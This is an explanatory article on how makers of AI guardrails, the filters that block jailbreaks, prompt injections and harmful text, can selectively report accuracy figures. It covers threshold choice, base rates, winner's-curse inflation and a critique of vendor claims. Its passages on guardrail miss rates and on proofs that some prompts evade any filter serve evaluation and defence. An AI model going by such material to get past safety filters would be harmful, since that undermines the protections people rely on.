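# Selective reporting in claims about AI safety products and guardrails

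## What AI guardrails are and how their accuracy is measured

An AI guardrail is a filter, separate from the AI model it protects, that flags or blocks harmful or manipulative text entering or leaving the model. Companies use guardrails with chatbots, customer-service assistants and software agents. Guardrail makers publish figures for how much harmful text their products catch and how rarely they stop harmless text, and buyers use those figures to choose between products. Selective reporting means publishing some results and not others because of how they came out. A guardrail maker can do this even if every figure it publishes is accurate, because a guardrail's score depends heavily on the test prompts, the settings and the measure, and the maker usually chooses all three.

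### What the filter does and who makes it

Most widely used AI models have safety training that leads them to refuse some requests. A guardrail adds a second check, which may be a list of rules, a statistical classifier or another language model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training), sorts guardrails by when they act. Some examine the user's prompt before the model receives it, others the model's internal signals while it works, and others the finished answer before the user sees it. When a guardrail blocks something, the user gets a stock refusal instead.

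Guardrails look for harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violence, and for attempts to manipulate the model. Microsoft divides manipulation in its documentation into attacks by the user, who tries to get around the system's rules, and attacks through documents, where a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Researchers call these hidden instructions indirect prompt injection. A product that is good at recognising hate speech may be poor at recognising injections.

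The products come in three common forms. The first is the open classifier model, which anyone can download, run and test. Meta released an early one in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) further trained a general language model on labelled conversations to answer "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the category of harm. The probability of that first word serves as a score. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) works in much the same way, with a score computed from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". IBM's models, introduced in *Granite Guardian* (2024), also check whether answers are supported by the documents they should be based on, and users can add their own criteria. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team added a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

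Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields are cloud services that the customer switches on. Prompt Shields returns a true-or-false verdict, and the customer decides whether a detection blocks the text or only adds a note to the record.

Commercial gateways sit between a company's applications and whatever models it uses. Examples include Lakera Guard, which Check Point now sells as Check Point AI Guardrails, and F5 AI Guardrails, which F5 (2025) launched when it completed its purchase of the start-up CalypsoAI. Red Hat describes F5's product as a layer that inspects the prompts going into a model and the responses coming out.

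Buyers differ on what counts as harmful, which limits what any accuracy figure can mean. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) contrast guardrails that sort text into a fixed list of risks with newer ones that apply a policy supplied by the customer. They gave 15 models and guardrails 1,000 conversations, each with written policies to apply. The best performer, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level and 12.9% at the hardest. This standard is strict, because missing one rule makes the whole answer wrong. Still, a guardrail that does well on its maker's definition of harm may do much worse on a customer's.

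### Hits, misses and false alarms

Nearly every published figure comes from four counts. The table shows these counts for an imaginary guardrail, first on a balanced test, with as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, and then on a day of live traffic.

| | Balanced test | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 | 99,500 |
| Hits (harmful, flagged) | 950 | 475 |
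| Misses (harmful, let through) | 50 | 25 |
| False alarms (harmless, flagged) | 10 | 995 |
| Correct passes (harmless, let through) | 990 | 98,505 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 99% | 32% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

Recall, which makers also call the detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches: 950 out of 1,000 in the balanced test. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 10 out of 1,000. Precision starts from the flagged items and is the share of them that are really harmful, 950 out of 960. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. In terms of the counts,

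F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

which gives 1,900 / 1,960, or 0.97. The correct passes do not enter into F1 at all.

Most guardrails compute a score for each item and flag the item when its score reaches a set threshold, so the counts depend on where that threshold is set. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent users. The threshold, together with the recall and false-positive rate that result from it, is called the guardrail's operating point. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested an open prompt-injection detector from the company ProtectAI. At its default threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 86% of the injections in their main test and wrongly flagged 22% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. At a threshold of 0.002, it caught 91% and wrongly flagged 32%.

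Commercial products let customers choose how strict the filter is. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four strengths, from None to High. At Low, the filter blocks only text that the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence, and at High it also blocks text rated with medium or low confidence. Check Point's *Policies* describes four levels for Lakera Guard and warns customers that the default, "Paranoid", is the strictest and will produce many false positives unless they configure the product. A detection rate for either product is therefore incomplete without the setting used and the false-positive rate at that setting.

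Researchers handle this problem in two ways. The first is to summarise performance over all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. But a customer has to run the product at one particular threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show how well it performs there. The second is to set every guardrail's threshold to give the same false-positive rate and then compare recall. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate because a system that screens every tool output sees far more harmless text than attacks. It also notes that choosing the threshold on the same harmless items used in the test favours the detectors.

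A false-positive rate, even one as low as 1%, applies only to the kind of harmless text it was measured on. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers ran their own filters on two sets of chemistry exam questions. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a harder specialist test. One of the detectors that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of harmless prompts that touched on security.

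Makers also publish attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks that get past the protected system. This rate depends on both the guardrail and the model behind it. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model produces an answer that a judge (a person or, more often, another AI model) rates as harmful. If 20 of 100 attacks pass the guardrail and the model refuses 15 of those, the attack success rate is 5%, although the guardrail missed 20%. With a more compliant model behind the same guardrail, the rate would be higher. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a pass-guardrail rate, which counts only the guardrail's misses.

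### What happens when attacks are rare

In the live column of the table, 500 of 100,000 requests are harmful. The guardrail catches 475 of them and raises 995 false alarms, so about two alarms in three are false, and F1 falls from 0.97 to 0.48. Nothing about the guardrail has changed. Its recall and false-positive rate are what they were; only the mix of traffic is different. If p is the share of harmful items, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

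precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

When p, the share of traffic that is attacks, is small enough, even 1% of the harmless traffic outnumbers the attacks. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel. AUROC does not depend on p, so it does not reflect this problem.

The effect is just as large with real detectors. The precision of Shire and Kim's detector with the F1 above 0.98 falls from 0.893 when one prompt in ten is an attack to 0.070 when one in a thousand is. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied related detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an AI agent's actions. One of them had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true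 one, and its precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on how many of the harmless sessions were difficult.

Published tests seldom look like this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the items in the test sets that also included normal activity, and no evaluation varied the share. The data for the first Llama Guard had a similar mix. About 52% of its 13,997 labelled prompts were safe, and Inan and colleagues set aside a random quarter of the data for testing.

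A balanced test requires far less labeling than a sample of live requests. If one request in 200 is harmful, a tester would have to collect and label 200,000 live requests to find 1,000 harmful ones. Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over from a balanced test to live use if the live prompts resemble the test prompts, but precision and F1 cannot. Makers of open models report F1 in their tables more often than any other figure.

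The share of attacks in live traffic is also hard to know; Abbasi and colleagues call it small and unknown. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of attack rates. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. If attacks are 1% of traffic, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. If attacks are 0.1% of traffic, the defence needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% to reach about the same precision. Whether that precision is good enough depends on how disruptive an intervention is. More false alarms are acceptable when the intervention is a phone call before a large bank transfer than when it blocks routine calls.

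### The forms of selective reporting

All these dependencies give a guardrail's maker room to choose. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) argued that machine-learning researchers in general have to show a marked improvement, which gives them a reason to pick the datasets on which their method does well. Guardrail makers have the following choices.

- The test set. A maker can run ten collections of prompts and report the six best results. It can also favour easy items. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the hard cases for a guardrail are the ones near the edge of the policy, and a test full of blatant requests contains few of them.
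- The threshold. A maker can quote recall at a strict setting and false alarms at a lenient one, or pick the best setting for each test after seeing the scores. The Qwen team's averages take the better of the strict and loose modes on each benchmark, as a note to the results states.
- The metric. Recall, F1, AUROC and attack success rate can rank the same products differently, and a maker can lead with the kindest one or leave out the false-positive rate. Medical researchers call a close relative of this outcome switching.
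- The rival. The comparison may be with an old release, or with a product for another job. A small Llama Guard model that Shire and Kim included as a general safety filter caught only 42% of prompt injections.
- The product version. The figure may belong to a larger model than the one the customer runs, or to a release that the maker has since replaced.
- The judge. Where a judge decides which answers are harmful, a lenient one lowers the attack success rate.
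- Tests never published. A careful reader can sometimes spot the other choices in what a maker prints. A bad result that stays in the company leaves no trace.

None of these choices is improper in itself, since every test needs some prompts and some threshold. Selective reporting occurs when the maker decides what to publish based on the results. Disclosing a choice lets readers allow for it but doesn't lower the headline number. Choices can also go against the maker's interest. Inan and colleagues, for example, warned that their method of scoring rival services could make those services look better than they were.

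Selective reporting differs from both fraud and honest error. A fraudulent figure is invented or altered, so an honest repetition of the test would expose it, whereas a selectively reported figure may come out the same every time. An honest error, such as a mislabelled prompt or a bug in the scoring code, produces a wrong number whether or not it favours the maker. Honest error is harder to distinguish from selective reporting when a company looks for bugs only after disappointing results, because the remaining errors will then tend to make its product look better. Outsiders can rarely establish motive, but they can ask whether the maker settled its choices before seeing the results and whether it published every test it ran.

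### Who relies on the figures

Engineers use published scores to choose an open model and often keep its default threshold. Security teams use the scores to decide whether an AI application may go live, and Red Hat built its demonstration of F5's product around the questions in such a review. Compliance staff are another audience, and F5 offers them audit trails and templates for particular regulatory frameworks. A regulator who accepts a guardrail as evidence of adequate protection is relying indirectly on somebody's measurement of it.

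Some audits check a guardrail's settings without measuring its accuracy. For example, a cloud-audit rule from the security company Trend Micro requires at least medium strength for the content filters in Amazon's guardrails and classifies anything weaker as a high risk. An auditor can check that setting in seconds, but would need the filters' error rates to judge whether medium strength stops enough harmful text.

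Market lists give buyers an overview of products. On 20 November 2026, Agent Security Index listed 17 products in *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* and had checked each entry against the maker's own site, its code repository or another public source. The list also has a field for laboratory results, which was marked "pending" for all 17 products.

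## How choosing what to report raises a score

A guardrail's measured score depends partly on luck, because a test uses a sample of prompts and another sample would have given a slightly different score. A maker who runs several tests and publishes only the best result is therefore likely to publish a score that was raised by luck. The increase can be several points, and its expected size can be calculated with ordinary statistics.

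### The best of several variants

Suppose a maker trains ten variants of a guardrail, and each would catch 85% of harmful prompts in the long run. The maker tests every variant on 300 harmful prompts. The standard error of each measured recall, its typical distance from the true value, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 300) = 0.0206, or about 2.1 percentage points.

One variant may therefore score 83% and another 88% although they are equally good. If the maker releases the top scorer and reports its result, the expected figure is

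μ + σ × m_N,

where μ is the true recall, σ is the standard error and m_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses m_N to describe the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize. Its value comes from the integral

m_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

over all x, where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. Any of the N draws can be the largest, which gives the factor N, and the other N − 1 must all lie below it, which gives the power of Φ. For ten variants m_N is 1.54, so the expected headline is 85 + 1.54 × 2.06, or 88.2%.

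| Equal variants tested | m_N | Expected best score, 300 prompts | Expected best score, 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 88.2% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 89.6% | 86.5% |

Reporting only the best of several variants inflates the score, and the first few extra variants add most of the inflation. Using more prompts reduces it slowly. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this relationship for the larger of two noisy averages.

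The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent. If all ten are tested on the same 300 prompts, their errors are correlated, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores. A correlation of ρ multiplies the inflation from selection by √(1 − ρ), so at a correlation of 0.5 the inflation would be 2.2 points instead of 3.2.

Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer tends to find a better one. Suppose the true recalls vary around 85% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, as large as the measurement error. The top scorer of ten would then have an average score of 89.5% and an average true recall of 87.2%, so the maker would find a better product but still overstate its recall by 2.3 points. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences can only reduce this kind of inflation, so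 equal variants are the worst case. Choosing the best variant is sensible, but it is a mistake to publish the score that decided the choice, because a fresh set of prompts would give an unbiased one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented the practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes. The Arena's operators let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions there before its Llama 4 release. For 27 equal variants, m_N is about 2.0. The researchers also entered one model twice without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

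A ranking can overstate its leader even if nobody hides a result, because the top entrant tends to be lucky as well as good. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks, re-ranking the models each time and measuring how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' scores were inflated by 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points.

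### The most favourable test sets

A maker with only one variant can select among tests instead. Suppose it compares its guardrail with a rival whose true recall is also 85%, using ten sets of 300 harmful prompts. On each set, the difference between the two independent recall measurements has a standard error of 2.92 points, which is √2 times that of a single measurement. The maker's guardrail will score higher on about half the sets, and the maker publishes the five most favourable results.

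The five largest of ten standard normal draws are on average 1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.12, and their mean is 0.739. The lead on one set has a standard deviation of 2.92 points, so the expected average lead on the best five sets is 0.739 × 2.92, or 2.2 points, between two identical products. A reader who took the five sets for the whole test would compute a standard error of 2.92 / √5 = 1.3 points for the average lead. The expected lead is about 1.65 standard errors, which is the usual 5% threshold for a one-sided significance test, so the reader would find a "significant" advantage roughly half the time.

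It seems natural to demand more test sets. Komiyama and Maehara showed in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* that this can make things worse if the pool of available sets grows too. In the simplest case the maker reports a single set. The chance that at least one of N sets shows a false improvement at significance level α is

1 − (1 − α)^N,

which at the 5% level is 40% for ten sets and 92% for fifty. Their more general theorem covers a maker who publishes many sets but fewer than half of those available. Take the example above with 100 sets, of which the maker shows the best 50. The average lead barely moves, from 2.2 to 2.3 points, but its apparent standard error falls to 0.41 points. The false lead is now more than five standard errors from zero. Averaging removes the noise and leaves the bias, which then looks like solid evidence.

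Reporting more datasets does help when the pool is fixed, because fewer are left to hide. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing which four datasets to report, a researcher could make 46% of the methods look like the best one. Reporting six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Readers need to know how many datasets the maker ran, but published results rarely include that number. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) made a deliberately worthless idea look good on twenty hand-picked datasets, and noted that an outsider has essentially no way to tell a fair subset from a biased one.

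Komiyama and Maehara considered two corrections. The first compares the published average with what the best sets out of N would show by luck alone. This controls false claims, but it requires knowing N and rejects many real improvements of moderate size. They preferred the second, an "inspector" who draws fresh test sets at random from the same population and checks whether the published average is significantly higher than the new one. The maker also has to claim some minimum improvement, since the inspector cannot reliably catch a tiny exaggeration.

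They tested this on 66 classification datasets where gradient boosting, a standard algorithm, beats logistic regression on average. Picking the five datasets most favorable to logistic regression made it look better than gradient boosting, with a p-value of 0.0026. An inspector with five randomly drawn datasets detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. Choosing five datasets out of 66 is extreme selection, however. In the guardrail example, where five sets are chosen out of ten, the expected gap between the published lead and the lead the inspector measures is only 1.2 standard errors, and the inspector would usually miss it. With 50 published sets and 50 new ones, the gap would be about four standard errors.

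All these figures assume that the test sets are interchangeable, which is doubtful for guardrails. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared fifteen injection detectors at a 1% false-positive rate and found no relation between their rankings on two benchmarks. The detector PIGuard came first on one, catching 95.1% of injections, and thirteenth on the other, catching 2.1%. When results differ this much, choosing which test set to report can raise a score by far more than two points.

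### Tuning the threshold on the test

A maker can also try many thresholds on the test prompts and report the highest F1. This inflates the score, but a hundred thresholds inflate it much less than a hundred separate variants would, because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same prompts and so make highly correlated errors. The inflation is largest on small test sets.

Choosing a new threshold for each test set is worse, because the customer will run only one threshold. Suppose a product has two equally good settings, and each result has an independent standard error of 2.06 points. Taking the better result on each set raises the expected score on that set by 0.56 × 2.06, or about 1.2 points. Averaging over ten sets does not reduce this bias, since every set contributes the same amount. The Qwen team calculates its averages this way, using the better of two modes on each benchmark.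 Real differences between the sets add to the problem, because a strict setting may suit one set and a loose setting another, and no single setting gives the published average.

The best threshold can also vary widely by chance. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes it as common practice to tune each model to its own best operating point before comparing models. For example, *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) openly picks the thresholds that maximise F1 from each benchmark's own curves.

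Leaving every product at its default threshold can also favor some products over others. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that F1 for two open guardrails, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, peaked near a threshold of 0.1, well below the customary 0.5. A company that tunes its own product but leaves rivals at 0.5 can gain a lead from that alone. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) lists such selective tuning among 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions.

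The remedy is to tune the threshold on data separate from the test sets. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) chose a threshold of 0.65 on development data using a rule fixed beforehand, froze it, and then ran each test set once. The development data must include harmless prompts, because without them tuning doesn't penalize false alarms and will lower the threshold until the guardrail flags nearly everything.

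### Comparing guardrails at the same false-positive rate

Two guardrails may put their scores on different scales, so giving both a threshold of 0.5 does not make them equally strict. A matched comparison sets the thresholds so that both guardrails have the same false-positive rate. For guardrail i and threshold t, let R_i(t) be the recall and F_i(t) the false-positive rate. Both fall as t rises. The tester picks a false-positive rate f, finds the threshold t_i at which F_i(t_i) = f for each guardrail, and compares the recalls R_i(t_i). If f is 1%, t_i is the score that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed. Rescaling a guardrail's scores without changing their order changes t_i but not the recall.

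Matching also settles most arguments about the metric. Precision depends only on the recall R, the false-positive rate f and the share p of attacks in the traffic. So does F1, which in these terms is

F1 = 2pR / (pR + p + (1 − p)f).

With p and f the same for both products, precision and F1 both rise as R rises, so the guardrail with higher recall also has higher precision and F1, however rare attacks are.

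The ranking can still depend on f. In an invented example, guardrails A and B both give harmless prompts normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful prompts have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1 on A, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on B. A gives most attacks fairly high scores, while B gives many attacks very high scores but gives a minority scores typical of harmless text.

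| False-positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% | 48% |
| 1% | 57% | 63% |
| 2.3% | 69% | 69% |
| 5% | 80% | 75% |
| 10% | 89% | 80% |

Product A can look better than product B even if it catches fewer attacks at the false-positive rate a customer needs. If A's maker publishes its recall at a 10% false-positive rate and B's maker at 1%, the buyer sees 89% for A and 63% for B. A also has the higher AUROC, 0.96 to 0.91. But if a customer has 100,000 requests a day, 500 of them harmful, and can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%, both products would raise 995 false alarms a day, and B would catch 316 attacks to A's 285. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found cases where a detector generally ranked attacks above harmless prompts, but the attacks still scored below the threshold needed to keep false alarms rare.

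Lowering a detector's false-positive rate can substantially reduce its recall. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Meta's PromptGuard and found that lowering the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 1% cut recall from 22.8% to 12.8%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so buyers who can tolerate different rates can use the same results.

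A matched comparison needs many harmless prompts. With 300 prompts, a 1% false-alarm rate means only three false alarms, and the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, more than half the target rate, compared with 0.1 points for 10,000 prompts. The prompts used to set the threshold should also differ from the test prompts. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) used the same items for both in *GATE AI* and call this "double-dipping".

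Even a well-measured threshold may produce more false positives on other traffic. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate in one subject area and applied them in others. The median rate rose to 7%, but the rate was at least 26% in the worst one in twenty cases. If the product exposes its scores, a buyer can set the threshold again for the same false positive rate on a sample of its own harmless traffic.

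### What an impossibility proof means for a score

Even matched recall measures performance only on a particular collection of prompts. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can be robust to every prompt. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since adding words to one gives another. Only finitely many computer programs are shorter than a given length n, so most of these prompts can't be produced by any program that short. Suppose a checker, meaning any fixed procedure for verifying proofs, could confirm this for even one prompt. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt. For large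 n, this program would be shorter than n, which is a contradiction. Every checker therefore fails to confirm some truths about unacceptable prompts, and Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any set of rules.

The theorem alone does not support that last step. The unverifiable truth is about how complex a prompt is, and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about it. A guardrail that blocked everything would stop every attack but be useless. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) addresses this trade-off for filters on a model's output. If the model can produce any text and no algorithm can decide what the policy forbids, a filter that stops every forbidden text must also stop infinitely many permitted ones. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, but the proof does not show how to build it.

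These results count against a promise to stop every attack while letting all legitimate use through, but a reported recall of 95% can still be exactly right for the prompts in the test. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error. However, a low average error is limited comfort, because attackers look for the failures. If attackers make a fraction *a* of all requests, succeed with probability *s* and cause a loss of at least *L* each time they succeed, the expected loss per request is at least *a* × *s* × *L*, whatever the guardrail scored on ordinary prompts.

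The proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts that get past the guardrails, and Vassilev recommends continually searching for them and updating the guardrails. Each update also requires a new test, because the earlier score was measured under the previous rules.

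## What guardrail makers publish and what they leave out

Guardrail makers publish accuracy figures on product pages, in model cards and in technical papers, usually from tests they ran themselves. Many rank their own product first. *PolyGuard* (2025) put its multilingual model 5.5% ahead of open and commercial rivals. Six months later the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* placed Alibaba's models ahead of PolyGuard, and Wang and Li (2025) soon placed theirs ahead of Alibaba's in *OpenGuardrails*. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) claimed state-of-the-art results for a system in which language models debate whether an answer breaks a written policy. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reported a 5.0-point lead over Qwen3Guard, and Mistral AI advertises that its Shieldstral model matches or beats open guardrails up to seven times its size. These claims can all be true because the makers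 used different test sets, settings and averages.

Other makers claim less. OpenAI warned in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that a purpose-built classifier may do better than its own model on complex risks. The chip designer Exstill built a guardrail to show what its chips could run, and *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) puts that guardrail one point behind the best open rival. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) ranks the company HiveTraceLab's model third of the 35 it tested. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a win, a tie and a loss against a much larger model.

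The table compares six of these claims with two claims about commercial prompt filters, one for Lakera Guard and one for Gate, which Goehausen and Sousa described in May 2026. "Missing" means the maker does not report that item for the claim. In every row, the maker tested its own product.

| Guardrail and version | Figure claimed | Test set | False-positive rate | Threshold | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
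| Lakera Guard, autumn 2025 (Lakera) | False-positive rate "as low as 0.1-0.2%"; recall missing | Missing | 0.1–0.2% | Tuned for each customer; setting missing | None |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) | F1 of 90.0 on English prompts | 7 public sets | Missing | Better of two modes on each set | 7 open models |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 (Wang and Li) | F1 of 87.1 on English prompts | 6 public sets | Missing | Missing | 10 open models, with the same figures as in the Qwen report |
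| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B (Suleymanov and colleagues) | Average F1 of 86 | 8 sets of 50 to 450 items | On one hand-labelled set only | Fixed cut-offs on a rating from 2 to 6 | 17 guardrails and judge models |
| Gate, May 2026 (Goehausen and Sousa) | F1 of 97.4 | 16 public sets | 1.0% | One for all sets | Figures from other publications |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard, 4B (Manohararajah and Thangarasa) | F1 of 88.9 on English prompts | 7 public sets | 9.8% and 7.2% on two sets of harmless prompts | Better of two modes for F1; missing for false positives | 4 open models, which the maker ran |
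| HoloAegis, version 2 (Li and colleagues) | AUROC of 0.96, 0.99 and 0.62 | 3 public sets | 10.8% at 90% recall, on one set | Fixed on validation data; value missing | 2 open models, which the makers ran |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6B (Oblakov and colleagues) | Third of 35 on a combined score | 16 public and 3 internal groups | 26.8% | 0.5 | 34 open models, which the maker ran |

A maker that reports F1 on a mixed test set has already counted the false alarms, so leaving out the false-positive rate saves no work. *SingGuard* (2026) omits that rate but reports accuracy, precision and recall beside F1, which is enough for a reader to derive it. For Meta's Llama Guard 3 on a multilingual set of prompts, an accuracy of 80.8%, a precision of 95.7% and a recall of 58.1% imply a false-positive rate of about 2%. A buyer who saw only the F1 of 72 could not tell that nearly all the errors were missed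 attacks. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the raw counts for its multilingual test, 360 harmful responses missed and 1,482 harmless ones flagged, which work out to a miss rate of about 7% and a false-positive rate of about 6%.

### Gate AI and its matched comparisons

The most detailed criticism of these habits comes from Goehausen and Sousa of Constellation Network, a company with its own product to sell. They argue that makers of injection detectors often tune the threshold to each dataset or do not disclose it. In the results they collected from other publications on rival products, F1 and recall appeared most often and the false-positive rate least often.

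Their own test avoids both faults. They pooled 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets and divided them into five parts. They trained Gate on four parts, scored the fifth, and repeated this until every prompt had a score from a version that had not trained on it. They then chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that kept the overall false-positive rate to 1%, and applied that single threshold to every dataset. Gate caught 95.4% of attacks, with an F1 of 97.4. A maker that cared only about F1 would have led with the results at a threshold of 0.5, where the F1 rises to 98.7 but the false-positive rate rises to 4.2%.

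This procedure still gives Gate an advantage over its rivals. Each version was trained on four fifths of every dataset before being tested on the rest, while a rival may not have been trained on any of it. Goehausen and Sousa treat other makers' results for their own products as upper bounds because the training data may overlap with the test data, and the same caution applies to Gate. They also trained Gate with one whole dataset left out at a time, and it did much worse than average on ILION-Bench, whose prompts involve role-playing. The version customers run was trained further on internal data, so its results may differ.

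The abstract says that "for every external comparison" the authors re-tuned Gate's threshold to match the rival's published false-positive rate. A note under the main results table gives a narrower rule for every rival except Lakera. For each dataset, the authors go down the list of rivals, best first, and stop at the first one that has a published false-positive rate and for which re-tuning improves Gate's figure over its value at the usual threshold. If no rival meets both conditions, the table has no matched comparison for that dataset. Only three of the 15 datasets have one.

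On one of the three, the deepset injection data, Gate leads the best rival, Sentinel v2, by 2.8 points of F1 at its usual threshold. The matched comparison there is with a much weaker product, Vigil, which Gate leads by 30.2 points. On BIPIA, a set of indirect injections, Gate trails the best rival by 7.8 points at its usual threshold and leads by 3.9 after re-tuning. Matching a rival with a stricter false-positive rate would normally lower Gate's recall, and the rule drops exactly those comparisons. It does not guarantee a win, since Gate remains 1.6 points behind on ILION-Bench. A fair table would include the dropped comparisons, because they show a buyer how Gate performs when false alarms must be rarer.

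The paper uses a different rule for Lakera and reports the comparison whatever the result. Gate leads on all seven datasets, but only two are like-for-like comparisons, with leads of 6.4 and 3.0 points. Three others rely on an assumed false-positive rate of 1% for Lakera because no published figure existed, and the last two contain only harmless prompts. The text also says Gate ranks first on eight datasets, second on three and third on one, but the table also shows a fourth, a fifth and a seventh place. A patient reader can find all of this in the paper, and most makers disclose less, but the abstract and the summary both make Gate look better than the table does.

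### Lakera's false-positive rate

Goehausen and Sousa trace Lakera's advertised rate of 0.1–0.2% to an internal test, the Challenging Moderation Benchmark, with the model tuned for each customer. Lakera's own page supports only the part about tuning. There, Lakera links the figure to a feature that learns what normal traffic looks like in a customer's application and adjusts what the filter flags, but it names no test set for the figure. Lakera cites the benchmark further down the page to support a different claim, that a new multilingual moderation model produced 60% fewer false positives and improved accuracy by over 200% in languages such as Hindi. Accuracy that more than triples must have started below one in three.

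"As low as" describes the best results, and Lakera does not give the range across customers or the recall (the share of attacks caught) at the same settings. Tuning can lower false alarms by fitting the tool to a customer's traffic or by making it flag less of everything, and a buyer cannot tell which happened without knowing the recall. The page compares the figure with error rates of 1% to 20% for tools that scan program code, which do a different job.

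Goehausen and Sousa collected other researchers' measurements of Lakera Guard's false-positive rate, some of which are much higher than the rate Lakera advertises. The measured rates were 0.7% on the deepset data, 12.4% on NotInject, 17.4% on harmless prompts from the WildGuard data and 29.5% on ILION-Bench. These figures show that the advertised rate is a poor guide to how the product performs before tuning. They do not refute Lakera's claim, because NotInject consists of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, some of the measurements predate the autumn 2025 release, and public benchmarks differ from customers' traffic.

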